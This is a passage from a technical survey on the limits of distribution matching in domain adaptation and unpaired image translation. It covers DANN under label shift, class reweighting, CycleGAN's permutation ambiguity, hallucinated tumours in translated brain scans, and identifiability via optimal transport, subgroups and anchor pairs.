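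Two high-dimensional domains rarely overlap in all their features, as Johansson and colleagues acknowledge, and this was one reason for learning compact features. But support among the learned features cannot replace support among the inputs. If the extractor keeps the background and drops the animal, the source features cover the target features completely, yet the labels are still reversed. A method that requires support among the learned features must therefore also limit the information the extractor discards.

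### Digit accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the conflict between matching and accuracy appears in practice by training DANN on MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. They reduced all images to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels and used the same network throughout. The frequencies of the ten digits differ between the three collections, so the lower bound applies.

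In all four plotted transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the source training data kept rising throughout, so an engineer without target labels would think the classifier was still improving.

The pattern fits the theory, but on its own it is weak evidence for the cause. Ganin and colleagues had noticed a slight late decline on another benchmark, Office, a set of photographs of everyday objects. When they switched off the domain classifier, the decline became much larger. So at least some of the decline there came from fitting the source too closely, and matching the features reduced it. Zhao and colleagues show accuracy without adaptation only as a flat line, so their results don't rule out the same explanation for the digits.

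In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a better test, which kept the adversarial training and changed only what it was meant to match.

### Generalized label shift and class weights

Ordinary label shift requires that the inputs of each class look the same in both domains. This fails for most images, since a photographed digit and a handwritten one differ in nearly every pixel. Tachet des Combes and colleagues ask for the same thing in the features only. A representation Z = g(X) satisfies generalized label shift if, for every label y,

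P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y).

Features can match within each class even when the inputs differ. For instance, the outlines of a handwritten 4 and a printed 4 might look alike even though the images do not. When the label proportions differ, a perfect classifier is compatible with this condition but not with a full match of the features, because the true label, used as a feature, matches within each class.

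Under generalized label shift, the source and target errors of any classifier that takes Z as input add up to at most twice its "balanced error rate", which is its highest error rate on any single source class. An engineer can measure this rate with labeled source data.

The remaining problem is to train for the condition without target labels. If it holds, the target features are a mixture of the source classes in new proportions. So the target features should match a reweighted source, in which each example of class y has the weight

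w_y = P_T(Y = y) / P_S(Y = y).

We can work out the weights w from the classifier's mistakes on the source and its predictions on the target. Let C be the classifier's confusion matrix on the source, where the entry for (y, y′) is the share of all source examples that the classifier labels y and whose true class is y′. Let μ be the share of target examples that it assigns to each class. Under generalized label shift, the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both domains, so Cw = μ.

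Suppose, for example, that half of the source is positive, and that the classifier labels 90% of positives and 20% of negatives as positive. On the target it labels 83% of inputs as positive. The equations are

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₀ = 0.83
0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₀ = 0.17

and their solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. Multiplying by the source proportions gives a target that is 90% positive and 10% negative, with no target label used. In practice Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that fit these equations best, and average them with the previous weights after each pass through the data.

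On 100 transfer tasks built from MNIST and USPS by keeping random subsets of the classes, the reweighted DANN beat the plain one every time, by 6.55 percentage points on average. The gain was larger when the label distributions differed more. On standard benchmarks, whose classes are fairly balanced, the gains were only one to three points.

The results were more striking when they threw away 70% of the source examples from half of the classes:

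| Target accuracy with unbalanced source classes | VisDA | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.02% | 51.34% |
| Plain DANN | 52.85% | 51.83% |
| Reweighted DANN, estimated weights | 60.18% | 57.61% |
| Reweighted DANN, true weights | 62.10% | 60.87% |

VisDA tests transfer from synthetic to real images, and Office-Home covers household and office objects in several visual styles. Plain distribution matching raised the score on Office-Home by half a point.

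The unbalanced digits provide the test that Zhao and colleagues lacked. Plain DANN again peaked early and got worse, while the reweighted version kept improving. Tachet des Combes and colleagues then applied the true weights to one part of the objective at a time. Plain DANN reached 83.24%. Reweighting only the classification loss gave 84.52%, and reweighting only the adversarial loss gave 94.41%. Nearly all the gain came from changing the distribution that the features had to match, so the plain match was the main problem on these data.

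They also saw that the damage came from target examples of a class that was more common in the target than in the source. These examples landed on the features of classes that were less common in the target, because matching the totals forces the surplus onto other classes. All these accuracies are the best that each method reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. This probably overstates plain DANN's accuracy the most, since it declines after its peak.

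### Why reweighting can confirm a wrong match

The equation for the weights assumes generalized label shift, which training is supposed to bring about. The equation may still have a neat solution if this condition fails.

In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, a classifier that is perfect on the source predicts each label for half of the target inputs. The estimated weights for the two labels are therefore both 1, which is correct. The reweighted features match exactly, but the classifier mislabels every target input.

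The weights may also be wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the equation returns those weights. With 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, a network that has matched the features under equal weights predicts "positive" for half of the target, so the equation returns equal weights again. Training starts from equal weights, so a good result depends on the weights changing before the features match under them. On the digits, the weights came close to the true values but did not reach them.

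Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a condition under which a reweighted match is enough. The feature space must divide into one region per class, with every source and target example in the region for its class. This rules out reversed labels by assumption, and checking it for the target would again require target labels. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) also warns that the data may not identify the model when both kinds of shift are combined with a learned representation.

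A natural alternative is to match the features class by class, using the network's own guesses as target labels. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025), a paper on counting objects in images, takes this approach and includes the error rate of the guesses in its analysis. The approach works if the guesses are mostly right at the start, but if they are all reversed, matching class by class makes the reversal permanent.

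### Two kinds of invariance that exclude each other

Some methods try to match feature distributions both overall and within each class. Luo and Ren (2024) proved in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that no useful representation can do both under label shift.

The argument is short for two classes. Suppose that the features match class by class, and call their distributions A for positives and B for negatives. If a share p of the source and a share q of the target are positive, then the overall feature distributions are

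source: pA + (1 − p)B
target: qA + (1 − q)B

The difference between them is (p − q)(A − B). It is zero only if p = q, meaning there is no label shift, or A = B, meaning the features carry no information about the label. For more than two classes, Luo and Ren assume that the class distributions are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero.

In a DANN, a domain classifier that can do no better than chance can therefore be a sign of a bad representation. Suppose 60% of source examples and 40% of target examples are positive. If the representation separates the classes well and each class looks the same in both domains, the domain classifier should do better than chance, because a positive example is more likely to come from the source. If it can't, either the representation of a class differs between the domains or the features no longer carry information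 about the label.

Luo and Ren show that matching class by class is not sufficient either. If the classes overlap in the feature space, any classifier makes some errors, and the best compromise between the two kinds of error depends on how common each class is, so training has to account for the target proportions. If the features match class by class and the source is reweighted with the true weights, the source and target have the same joint distribution of features and labels, and every classifier has the same error on both. Luo and Ren also prove a rough converse, that the more information the features carry about the domain once the label is known, the more the labelling rules of the two domains must differ.

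These results establish what an engineer should aim for when the label proportions differ, but they don't make it easier to verify that the aim has been met. Without target labels, features that match class by class can look identical to features that match with the classes reversed.

### Later theory, 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly made the assumptions more explicit. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines DANN's domain classifier with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same input and different features to different inputs. The extractor first learns from unlabelled source and target data, and a classifier then learns from the source labels. With enough unlabelled data, the gap between the classifier's loss and the best achievable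 loss shrinks in proportion to m^(−β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of labelled examples, β measures the smoothness of the functions involved, and d is the number of features.

To extend this guarantee from the source to the target, Jiao and colleagues assume that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that the same features have the same label probabilities. The 2019 counterexample satisfies the first assumption but violates the second. Together, the two assumptions imply equal label proportions, so they exclude label shift. The new guarantee covers how fast a classifier learns once it has the right features, but not how to find those features.

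*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives conditions under which unlabelled target data determine the distribution of the target labels. The class distributions must be linearly independent, every class must occur in the target, and the change between the domains must belong to a specified family of functions. The last condition rules out the wrong answers, as it does in the location-scale model.

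Another criticism of impossibility theorems is that they concentrate on the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) study the average case under covariate shift. They start from a probability distribution over possible problems, each with a source, a target and a labelling rule, and measure in bits how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data. They prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on the average error of every learner.

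If the true labelling of the counterexample's target and its reverse are equally likely given all the data, each target label has one bit of uncertainty, and no learner can average less than 50% error. If background knowledge makes one labelling 99% likely, the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the best learner averages 1% error. The impossibility theorem is true in both situations, but in the second it describes a case that seldom arises. The matched distributions cannot supply that background knowledge, so it has to come from another source.

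In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain the missing information from additional labelled domains. They assume that the same invertible function generates the inputs in every domain from a few hidden variables, and that the domains differ only in how these variables and the label influence each other. If these influences vary enough between the labelled domains, a learner can recover the variables that matter for the label.

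The learner has to recover them as three separate groups rather than a single block: the causes of the label, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Each group responds differently when a domain changes. In an example from Ng and colleagues, a horse's head is a cause of the label "horse", and a saddle is an effect of it. They prove that, given this separation, the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels is identifiable, even when any of the influences may have changed.

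One of their conditions requires 2n + |M| + 1 sufficiently different labelled domains, where n is the number of hidden variables and |M| is the number of links between them. Four variables with three links would need twelve labelled domains, whereas the standard DANN experiments have one.

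## Image translation without pairs, 2017 to 2020

Domain adaptation only has to preserve each input's label, but an image translator has to preserve much more. For example, a horse that becomes a zebra should keep its pose and surroundings. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which uses a reversibility constraint meant to help preserve this content without labels or pairs. An image translated to the other domain and back should return to the original, just as a sentence translated from English to French and back should. CycleGAN became the starting point for many later translators.

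### Two maps and a round trip

CycleGAN trains a map G from the source to the target and a map F from the target back to the source. Each map is a neural network that competes with a second network, the discriminator, in an arrangement called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, much as the domain classifier in a DANN tells source features from target features. The map learns to fool it. If P is the distribution of source images and Q that of target images, the loss is

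D(G#P, Q) + D(F#Q, P) + λ (E_P‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E_Q‖G(F(y)) − y‖).

Here D is the mismatch between two distributions, which the discriminators estimate. It is zero only if the distributions are equal. The terms in brackets are the round-trip loss, or "cycle consistency loss", which measures how far each image is from its reconstruction. The weight λ is 10.

Zhu and colleagues added the round trip because matching the target distribution was not enough. A large enough network can send the source images to any permutation of the target images and still match that distribution. In practice, networks trained on the matching losses alone also tended to send all inputs to the same output, from which no F could recover the original images.

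Zhu and colleagues tested CycleGAN, which trains without pairs, on street photographs with known label maps, which mark each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. CycleGAN labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 53% for matching distributions alone and 85% for a network trained on pairs. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, was 0.16 for CycleGAN, 0.07 for matching alone and 0.32 for the paired network. One of CycleGAN's errors was to swap the labels for trees and buildings. Zhu and colleagues suggested that resolving this ambiguity might require some weak supervision about meaning.

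### Why the round trip does not fix the pairing

Translating an image with G and then back with F can recover the original even if G swaps meanings, as long as F reverses the swap. If G labels trees as buildings and F draws trees wherever the label is "building", the original photograph comes back. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, give the example of a translator from handbags to shoes that turns stripes into checks and checks into stripes. Both patterns still occur in the output, and a striped bag becomes a checked shoe, which is translated back into a striped bag.

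Moriakov and colleagues proved the general result. Suppose that G and F have zero loss, and let m be a measure-preserving automorphism of the source. Replace G with G∘m and F with m⁻¹∘F. All four terms of the loss are still zero:

1. The source still matches the target, by the earlier argument: (G∘m)#P = Q.
2. The target still matches the source: (m⁻¹∘F)#Q = m⁻¹#(F#Q) = m⁻¹#P = P, because m⁻¹ also preserves P.
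3. A source image still returns: m⁻¹(F(G(m(x)))) = m⁻¹(m(x)) = x.
4. A target image still returns: G(m(m⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y.

For the two bell curves from earlier, the wrong map G(x) = 3 − x has the inverse F(y) = 3 − y, so the round trip gives 3 − (3 − x) = x. The round-trip loss rules out maps that merge different inputs, but it is zero for every invertible map paired with its exact inverse.

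Neural networks do learn maps that match the target distribution but change the meaning of individual inputs. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST digits into MNIST digits, where the natural solution is to leave every image unchanged. The network instead tended to permute the digits, for example by turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

### What the identity loss rules out

When Zhu and colleagues translated Monet's paintings into photographs, daytime scenes often became sunsets. To prevent this they added an identity loss, which gives each map images that are already in its output domain and penalises any change:

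E_Q‖G(y) − y‖ + E_P‖F(x) − x‖.

This helped preserve the colours, but it constrains G only on target images. If the source and target have no images in common, G could in principle leave every target image unchanged and still scramble the source images.

Moriakov and colleagues analysed a slightly different version, which penalises the translation itself for changing its input: E_P‖G(x) − x‖ + E_Q‖F(y) − y‖. Let α be its weight, and let L be the total loss including this term. For a smooth automorphism m whose inverse stretches distances by at most a factor C, they proved that

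L(G∘m, m⁻¹∘F) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(G, F) + 2α E_P‖m(x) − x‖.

If an automorphism m moves images only slightly and its inverse does not stretch distances, the total loss can rise only slightly. The loss may also fail to exclude an automorphism that moves images a long way, especially when the domains are far apart. For the bell curves with means 0 and 3, the right map x + 3 changes its input by 3, and the wrong map 3 − x changes its input by 3.12 on average. The identity penalty therefore barely separates them, although their outputs differ by 1.6 on average. If the target mean were 10, the two penalties would differ by less than a millionth. If the two domains were identical, the penalty would be 0 for leaving every input unchanged and 1.6 for the flip, so it would clearly favor the right map. Both versions of the identity loss give these figures.

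Moriakov and colleagues also tested the penalty on brain scans, translating between T1 and Flair, two types of magnetic resonance image. They mirrored the outputs left to right, hypothesizing that this would leave the population of scans nearly unchanged. They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares each output with its true counterpart. A drop of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times as large.

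| Identity weight α | Loss | Loss, mirrored | Accuracy, T1 to Flair | Accuracy, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, mirroring raised the loss by about a fifth and the squared error roughly sevenfold. With the identity loss weighted at 10, mirroring multiplied the loss by five, so the penalty discouraged this particular automorphism. It did little to improve the accuracy of the unmirrored translations.

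### When automorphisms exist

A mirror image is an obvious symmetry, but the exchange of ranks described earlier works without one. For a single feature, let u(x) be the share of the population at or below x. If u is continuous and strictly increasing, the exchange is

m(x) = u⁻¹(1 − u(x)).

De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, used the recipe for several dimensions, which rotates a normal distribution, to construct complete CycleGAN solutions. Let N_P and N_Q be invertible maps that turn the source and the target into a standard normal distribution. For any rotation R about zero, the maps

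G = N_Q⁻¹∘R∘N_P and F = N_P⁻¹∘R⁻¹∘N_Q

match both populations and undo each other. Each angle gives a different solution, so there are infinitely many. The proof requires both distributions to have densities.

Photographs may not meet that condition, because they probably fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. The existence theorem of Moriakov and colleagues is broader. It applies to any probability space that is equivalent to an interval plus a countable number of isolated points, as long as the space has a continuous part or two points of equal weight. But the automorphism it provides may be very irregular. For example, it may exchange two equally likely pieces of the population, and a network might be unable to learn it.

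Moriakov and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about smooth automorphisms. It assumes that a generator maps standard normal noise one to one onto the images, and that both the map and its inverse are smooth. Every rotation of the noise then gives a smooth automorphism of the images. They argue that the assumption is realistic for natural images, since invertible generators such as Glow already produce good images.

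### Tumours that appear and disappear

In all these examples, the target contains the right counterparts in the right proportions, which may not be true when engineers gather the two collections separately. Cohen, Luck and Honari tested the consequences in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) by translating Flair brain scans into T1 scans. They used synthetic scans with both versions of every slice. Half of the 1,700 slices showed tumours. They drew the training sets from 1,400 slices and kept the other 300 for testing, of which 53% showed tumours.

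They varied the share of tumour images in the target training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. At each of the 11 settings they trained three models, for a total of 33:

- CycleGAN learned from unpaired scans. Half of its source images always showed tumours, whatever the share in the target.
- A conditional GAN learned from pairs. Its discriminator sees the source scan together with the real or generated T1 scan.
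- A third network also learned from pairs, but with a plain L1 loss and no discriminator. This loss is the average absolute difference between each pixel of the output and the same pixel of the true T1 scan.

For the two paired methods, the source had to have the same share of tumours as the target. A classifier then labelled the 300 translated scans in place of a doctor. It was 80% accurate on the test set, so individual labels are unreliable, but a trend across the 11 settings is still informative.

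With CycleGAN, the share of scans classified as showing tumours rose with the share in the target training set. The model trained on healthy targets removed tumours from scans of patients who had them, and the one trained only on tumour targets added them to scans of healthy brains. Matching the target distribution exactly forces such errors when the proportions of tumour images differ, as it does in domain adaptation when the label proportions differ. For example, if half the source images and 80% of the target images show tumours, the model has to add tumours to at least 30% of the source images to match exactly. The round-trip loss, which requires F to restore the original scan, need not prevent this because, as Cohen and colleagues note, a translated image can carry encoded information for the reconstruction.

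The classifier's readings of the conditional GAN's images were more stable, but the GAN's pixel error changed with the share of tumours in training. Cohen and colleagues plotted these errors but did not list the values. In the sample images from both GANs, tumours became larger as the share rose, even in scans that the classifier read correctly at every setting, so the damage was greater than the readings showed.

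The L1 network was the most consistent. Its error was high only when it had trained on no tumours and was then given scans that contained them. Its loss compares each output with that scan's own counterpart, pixel by pixel, and has no term that compares the output population with the target population. Changing the share of tumour images changes how often tumour tissue appears in training, but not the correct output for that tissue. The network therefore needs some examples of each kind of tissue, but the proportions do not have to be right. Training on tumour images alone was enough for it to translate healthy scans, because every brain with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

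CycleGAN's worse result could have several causes, including its lack of paired images and the different proportions of tumour images in its two training sets. The conditional GAN and the L1 network are easier to compare because both trained on the same pairs. They differ mainly in the conditional GAN's discriminator, which made its translations depend more on how common tumours were in the training data.

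Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data. Their experiment concerns the errors a translator must make to match the target distribution when tumours are more common in one set of images than in the other. When the proportions are equal, a correct translator can match the distribution exactly, but so can one that moves the tumours to other patients.

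### The case for simple maps

CycleGAN can turn a horse into the corresponding zebra even though many wrong solutions exist. Galanti and colleagues proposed that the intended map is usually the simplest one that matches the populations well. They measure a map's complexity by the number of layers in the shallowest network that computes it. In their view, researchers choose networks that are just large enough to match the target and too small to compute a map that scrambles which input goes with which output.

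Their smallest example has points spread evenly along a line segment of length 1, with a parallel segment as the target. Infinitely many maps turn the first distribution into the second. A network with a single hidden layer of two units can compute only two of them, one that keeps each position x the same and one that sends it to 1 − x.

They then varied the number of layers in DiscoGAN, a translator similar to CycleGAN, on photographs of faces. In the table, mismatch is the distance between the output and target populations, and similarity compares the features a face-recognition network computes for the input and output. Similarity is higher when the person is easier to recognise.

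| Layers | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men to women: mismatch | 0.527 | 0.203 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Men to women: similarity | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Removing glasses: mismatch | 0.323 | 0.159 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Removing glasses: similarity | 0.470 | 0.391 | 0.347 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.146 |

Deeper networks matched the populations better but preserved each person's identity less well, as the hypothesis predicts. The four-layer scores are less meaningful, because a network can keep a face similar by barely changing it. Galanti and colleagues also found that matching without a round-trip loss gave sensible results for faces and for turning outlines into shoes, but not for turning handbags into shoes.

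Galanti and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Roughly, the number of distinct simplest maps is no greater than the number of distinct maps that nearly preserve the source distribution and have at most twice the complexity. The same holds for the target distribution. The proof assumes that a network's function determines its weights, apart from rearrangements that leave the function unchanged, but they show this only for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem is also useful only if simple automorphisms are rare. To look for them, Galanti and colleagues trained DiscoGAN to map a set of images to itself and rewarded it for changing them. Shallow networks still left the images unchanged, and deeper ones changed the background colour. Still deeper networks found other maps, but mapping back did not recover the original images. The permuted digits of Moriakov and colleagues are evidence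 against simple automorphisms being rare, since their network changed the digits without any reward for doing so.

A preference for simplicity also cannot distinguish x from 1 − x, because the two are equally complex. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention that DiscoGAN sometimes maps cars to cars in the mirrored pose. Choosing the network's depth by lowest mismatch can also fail. For the translation from men to women, the twelve-layer network had the lowest mismatch but also the lowest similarity.

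The size of the random starting weights matters as well as depth. In a toy problem, de Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN recovered the correct pairs when these weights were small (a scale of 0.01) and lost them when they were large (a scale of 1). With small starting weights, training seems to favour maps that move points as little as possible, which helps only when the correct map is also a small change.

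Images of single digits illustrate the problem. In one domain, 0s are on the left and 1s are on the right. In the other, the positions are swapped. A user might want to change the digit and keep its position, or to move the digit and keep its identity. CycleGAN succeeded on the first task 99.9% of the time and on the second 0% of the time. The two tasks have the same source and target images, so no method that uses only these images can do well on both. De Bézenac and colleagues reached 83.4% on the second task by making their method ignore the features that encode position. Later theorems establish what kinds of extra information are enough to recover the right map.

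### Flow-based translators in 2025 and 2026

CycleGAN now serves mostly as a baseline. Many newer translators use flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity for every point and time, and an image moves from the source distribution to the target by following these velocities. Training usually pairs source and target images at random, which is a valid coupling but contains no information about which images correspond.

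Shrestha and Fu compared flow matching models with CycleGAN, a method from 2017, on photographs of faces and Bitmoji cartoons. They measured how far the content of the output was from that of the input, so lower scores are better. CycleGAN scored 0.63 and standard flow matching scored 0.66. Flow matching also scored 0.66 when the training pairs were chosen by optimal transport, which pairs images so as to move them as little as possible. Neither version of flow matching therefore preserved the person better than CycleGAN did.

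In *UniCycleFlow*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that matching alone does not determine how each image should be translated. They replace the random pairs with pairs that the model generates, using adversarial matching and a round-trip loss. The argument about m and m⁻¹ applies to both losses, so the choice between exact solutions depends on the rest of the method, including a penalty on changes in image features along the path. Their Fréchet inception distance, averaged over ten tasks, is 54.2, which improves greatly on 113.5 for a flow trained on random pairs and 137.6 for CycleGAN. However, this measure compares the features of two populations of images, so it cannot detect wrong pairings.

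The recent evidence on digits comes from translators that are not flow-based. Shrestha and colleagues used MNIST as the source and the same digits rotated by 90 degrees as the target, and measured the pixel error between each output and the correctly rotated input. CycleGAN's error was 0.60, and five other translators that use neither labels nor pairs had errors between 0.62 and 0.81. The error was 0.35 for a method that uses digit labels and 0.20 for their own method, which uses a single known pair. Neither Shrestha and Fu nor Zhou and colleagues measured digit identity. These studies therefore do not test whether current flow-based translators swap digits as readily as CycleGAN does, although the results on faces give no reason to think they do not.

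## When unpaired matching finds the right counterpart, 2018 to 2026

Unpaired matching can recover the right map if a further requirement rules out all the others. CycleGAN's choice of map depends mostly on its training procedure, which tends to favour small changes. Optimal transport makes that preference explicit by selecting the map that moves the points least among all those that match the two populations. Other methods rely on known subgroups, a single known pair, or the assumption that the map preserves distances.

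### The map that moves points least

Let c(x, y) be the cost of moving a point from x to y, usually the squared distance between them. Optimal transport looks for the map T that minimises

E_P c(x, T(x)), subject to T#P = Q.

For the two bell curves with means 0 and 3, the map x + 3 moves every point by 3, so its average squared distance is 9. The mirror image 3 − x moves a point by 3 − 2x, so its average squared distance is 9 + 4 = 13. Optimal transport therefore selects x + 3. In one dimension it always keeps the points in their original order.

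Yann Brenier proved that exactly one map minimizes total squared distance, in any number of dimensions, if the source has a density and both populations have finite variance. De Bézenac and colleagues use a related theorem for two populations with densities. It applies when each move from x to y adds a strictly convex function of x − y to the total being minimized, which means roughly that one long move adds more than two moves of half the length. Plain distance does not have this property. Suppose points at 0 and 1 have to fill the positions 1 and 2. Both can move by 1, or the point at 1 can stay while the other moves by 2. The total distance is 2 either way, but the total squared distance is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

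The best map can be unique and still be wrong. Suppose content A lies at (1, 0) and its true counterpart at (−1, 1), while content B lies at (−1, 0) and its true counterpart at (1, 1). The true pairing moves each point 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, a squared distance of 5 per point and 10 in total. The swapped pairing moves each point straight up by 1, for a total of 2. Optimal transport that minimizes total squared distance therefore matches each content to the other's counterpart.

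To see when this happens, write a and b for the two source points and a′ and b′ for their true counterparts. Expanding the squares gives

cost of the true pairing − cost of the swapped pairing = −2 (a − b) · (a′ − b′).

The true pairing has the smaller total squared distance if the arrow from b to a and the arrow from b′ to a′ point in directions less than 90 degrees apart. In the example they point in opposite directions, so the true pairing has the larger total, 10 rather than 2, and the formula gives this difference of 8.

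A long move is therefore harmless if it is the same for every content. Suppose that the change of style moves each content by a common vector plus its own remainder. If every remainder is shorter than half the distance between the two closest contents, the true pairing has the lowest cost, however long the common vector is. This is because subtracting the common vector changes the cost of every pairing by the same amount, and afterwards each source point is nearer to its own counterpart than to any other. In the example, the common vector is (0, 1) and the remainders are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The condition fails because the remainders have length 2 and half the distance between the contents is 1.

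In a large population some contents lie very close together, so the condition will fail for some of them, although confusing near neighbours does little harm. Rotations are a more serious problem. Brenier also showed that the best map is the gradient of a convex function. Shifts and stretches along perpendicular axes are such gradients, but rotations are not. If the true map rotates the cloud by even a few degrees, optimal transport returns a different map. De Bézenac and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CycleGAN, which found sensible pairs when the target was a shifted copy of the source, but not when the target was also rotated.

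De Bézenac and colleagues tested squared distance on the images in which 0s and 1s trade places, using a learned encoding of each image. Like CycleGAN, the method nearly always changed the digit and kept its position, and it never moved the digit without changing it. Changing the digit covered less distance in that encoding than moving it. To make the method move the digit instead, they used position labels, which supplied information that the two populations lacked. They trained a classifier on these labels to recognise the digit's position, found the features it relied on and left those features out of the distance.

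Matching by squared distance in a given representation thus assumes that an input's true counterpart, the one with corresponding content, is nearby once any common shift is removed. Later optimal transport maps for steering depend on the same assumption.

### Matching within known subgroups

Sometimes an engineer knows an attribute that the change of style should leave alone, such as a person's gender in a photograph that is to become a cartoon. The map can then be required to match men to men and women to women. Shrestha and Fu introduced this idea in 2024 as diversified distribution matching. If u is the attribute and has Q possible values, they look for one invertible map g such that

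g#P(x | u = q) = Q(y | u = q) for every value q,

where P(x | u = q) is the distribution of the source items with that value and Q(y | u = q) is the distribution of the target items with it.

Comparing subgroups separately can expose a wrong map that matches the overall distribution. Suppose half the source follows a bell curve centred on −1 and the other half a bell curve centred on 1, both with standard deviation 1, and the correct map is x + 3. The mirror image 3 − x also matches the target as a whole, because the source is symmetric about zero. But it sends the first subgroup to a bell curve centred on 4, while that subgroup's true target is centred on 2.

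Shrestha and Fu's theorem requires the subgroups to be "sufficiently diverse", which means that for any two non-overlapping regions A and B of the source space, each open and connected, at least one subgroup must have a different share of its items in A than in B. Under this condition, every exact solution equals the true map, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

By the earlier argument about automorphisms, a wrong solution has the form g∘m, where m must now preserve every subgroup's distribution. If m moves some point, it carries a small region A around that point to a region B that does not overlap A. Because m preserves these distributions, A and B contain the same share of each subgroup. The diversity condition rules out any such pair of regions, so m cannot move any point.

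The condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of dimensions grows. Shrestha and Fu state that two subgroups can be enough, and they are enough in the one-dimensional example. In two dimensions, if the subgroups are two round normal clouds of equal spread, reflecting the plane across the line through their centres leaves both clouds unchanged, so a third subgroup is needed. In d dimensions, any d centres lie in a flat subspace, and reflecting across it leaves all d clouds unchanged. At least d + 1 subgroups of this kind are therefore needed, which means at least 4,097 for points with 4,096 coordinates.

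Subgroups that do not overlap, such as the ten digits, never satisfy the condition. For example, two separate regions could each contain 5% of the 4s and no other digits, so every subgroup would have the same share in both. A map could therefore turn every 4 into a rotated 4 but still swap slanted 4s with upright ones. Shrestha and Fu prove that small violations of the condition do limited damage, but how much a label such as "4" helps depends on how varied the 4s are. Swaps within a digit may partly explain why their method had a higher pixel error on rotated digits than the method with one known pair.

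The first version of the method was a GAN with a separate discriminator for each subgroup. In 2025 Shrestha and Fu adapted it to flow matching, which normally learns from straight paths between source and target points. In one of their examples, the paths of two subgroups cross halfway. The network learns the average of the two directions at the crossing, so points turn aside and end in the other subgroup's target. Shrestha and Fu therefore gave each subgroup its own learned, curved paths. Minimizing the sum of the subgroups' losses still failed on some runs, because training could lower the total by altering the paths without transporting every subgroup correctly. Their final criterion fits a separate velocity field to each subgroup and makes all the fields agree.

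Both versions need the attribute for every item in both collections. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, use no such labels and assume that content and style are statistically independent. In their model, one invertible function generates every item from a content part and a style part, and only the distribution of styles differs between domains. The learner splits each item into two parts so that the first has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the second. If the styles vary enough, the first part contains exactly the content. To translate an item, one keeps its content and takes a style from the target domain.

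This theorem can hold with as few as two domains, whereas earlier results needed 2s + 1 domains for s style variables. But it requires any set of content-style combinations that singles out certain styles to have different probabilities in at least two domains. Suppose the style in two domains follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 in one and on 1 in the other. Styles between 0 and 1 then make up 34% of both domains, so even this simple case falls outside the theorem. Independence also means that contents occur in the same proportions in every domain, which was not true of the brain scans with different shares of tumours.

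### One known pair and a sparse map

Labelling every item takes a lot of work, but it is often easy to find one anchor pair, which is a source item and its true counterpart. For a round normal cloud in two dimensions, one anchor pair is not enough to determine the map, because reflecting the cloud across the line through its centre and the anchor moves almost every other point but leaves the anchor and the distribution unchanged. Shrestha and colleagues proved in 2026 that one anchor pair is enough if the map is also sparse in a particular sense.

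Their condition concerns the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column k is the rate at which output i changes with input k. If that entry is zero everywhere, input k has no influence on output i. For each input, there must be a set of outputs that all depend on it and have no other input in common. Suppose output 1 depends on inputs 1 and 2, output 2 on inputs 2 and 3, and output 3 on inputs 1 and 3. Then outputs 1 and 3 share only input 1, outputs 1 and 2 share only input 2, and outputs 2 and 3 share only input 3, so the condition holds. It fails if every output depends on every input.

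Among the invertible maps that match the two populations and send the anchor to its counterpart, the method chooses the one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries on average. The proof that this is the true map has three steps:

1. Sparsity reduces the possible errors to a simple kind. By an earlier theorem on separating mixed signals, and under a further technical assumption, the chosen map can differ from the true one only by reordering the input coordinates and transforming each one separately.
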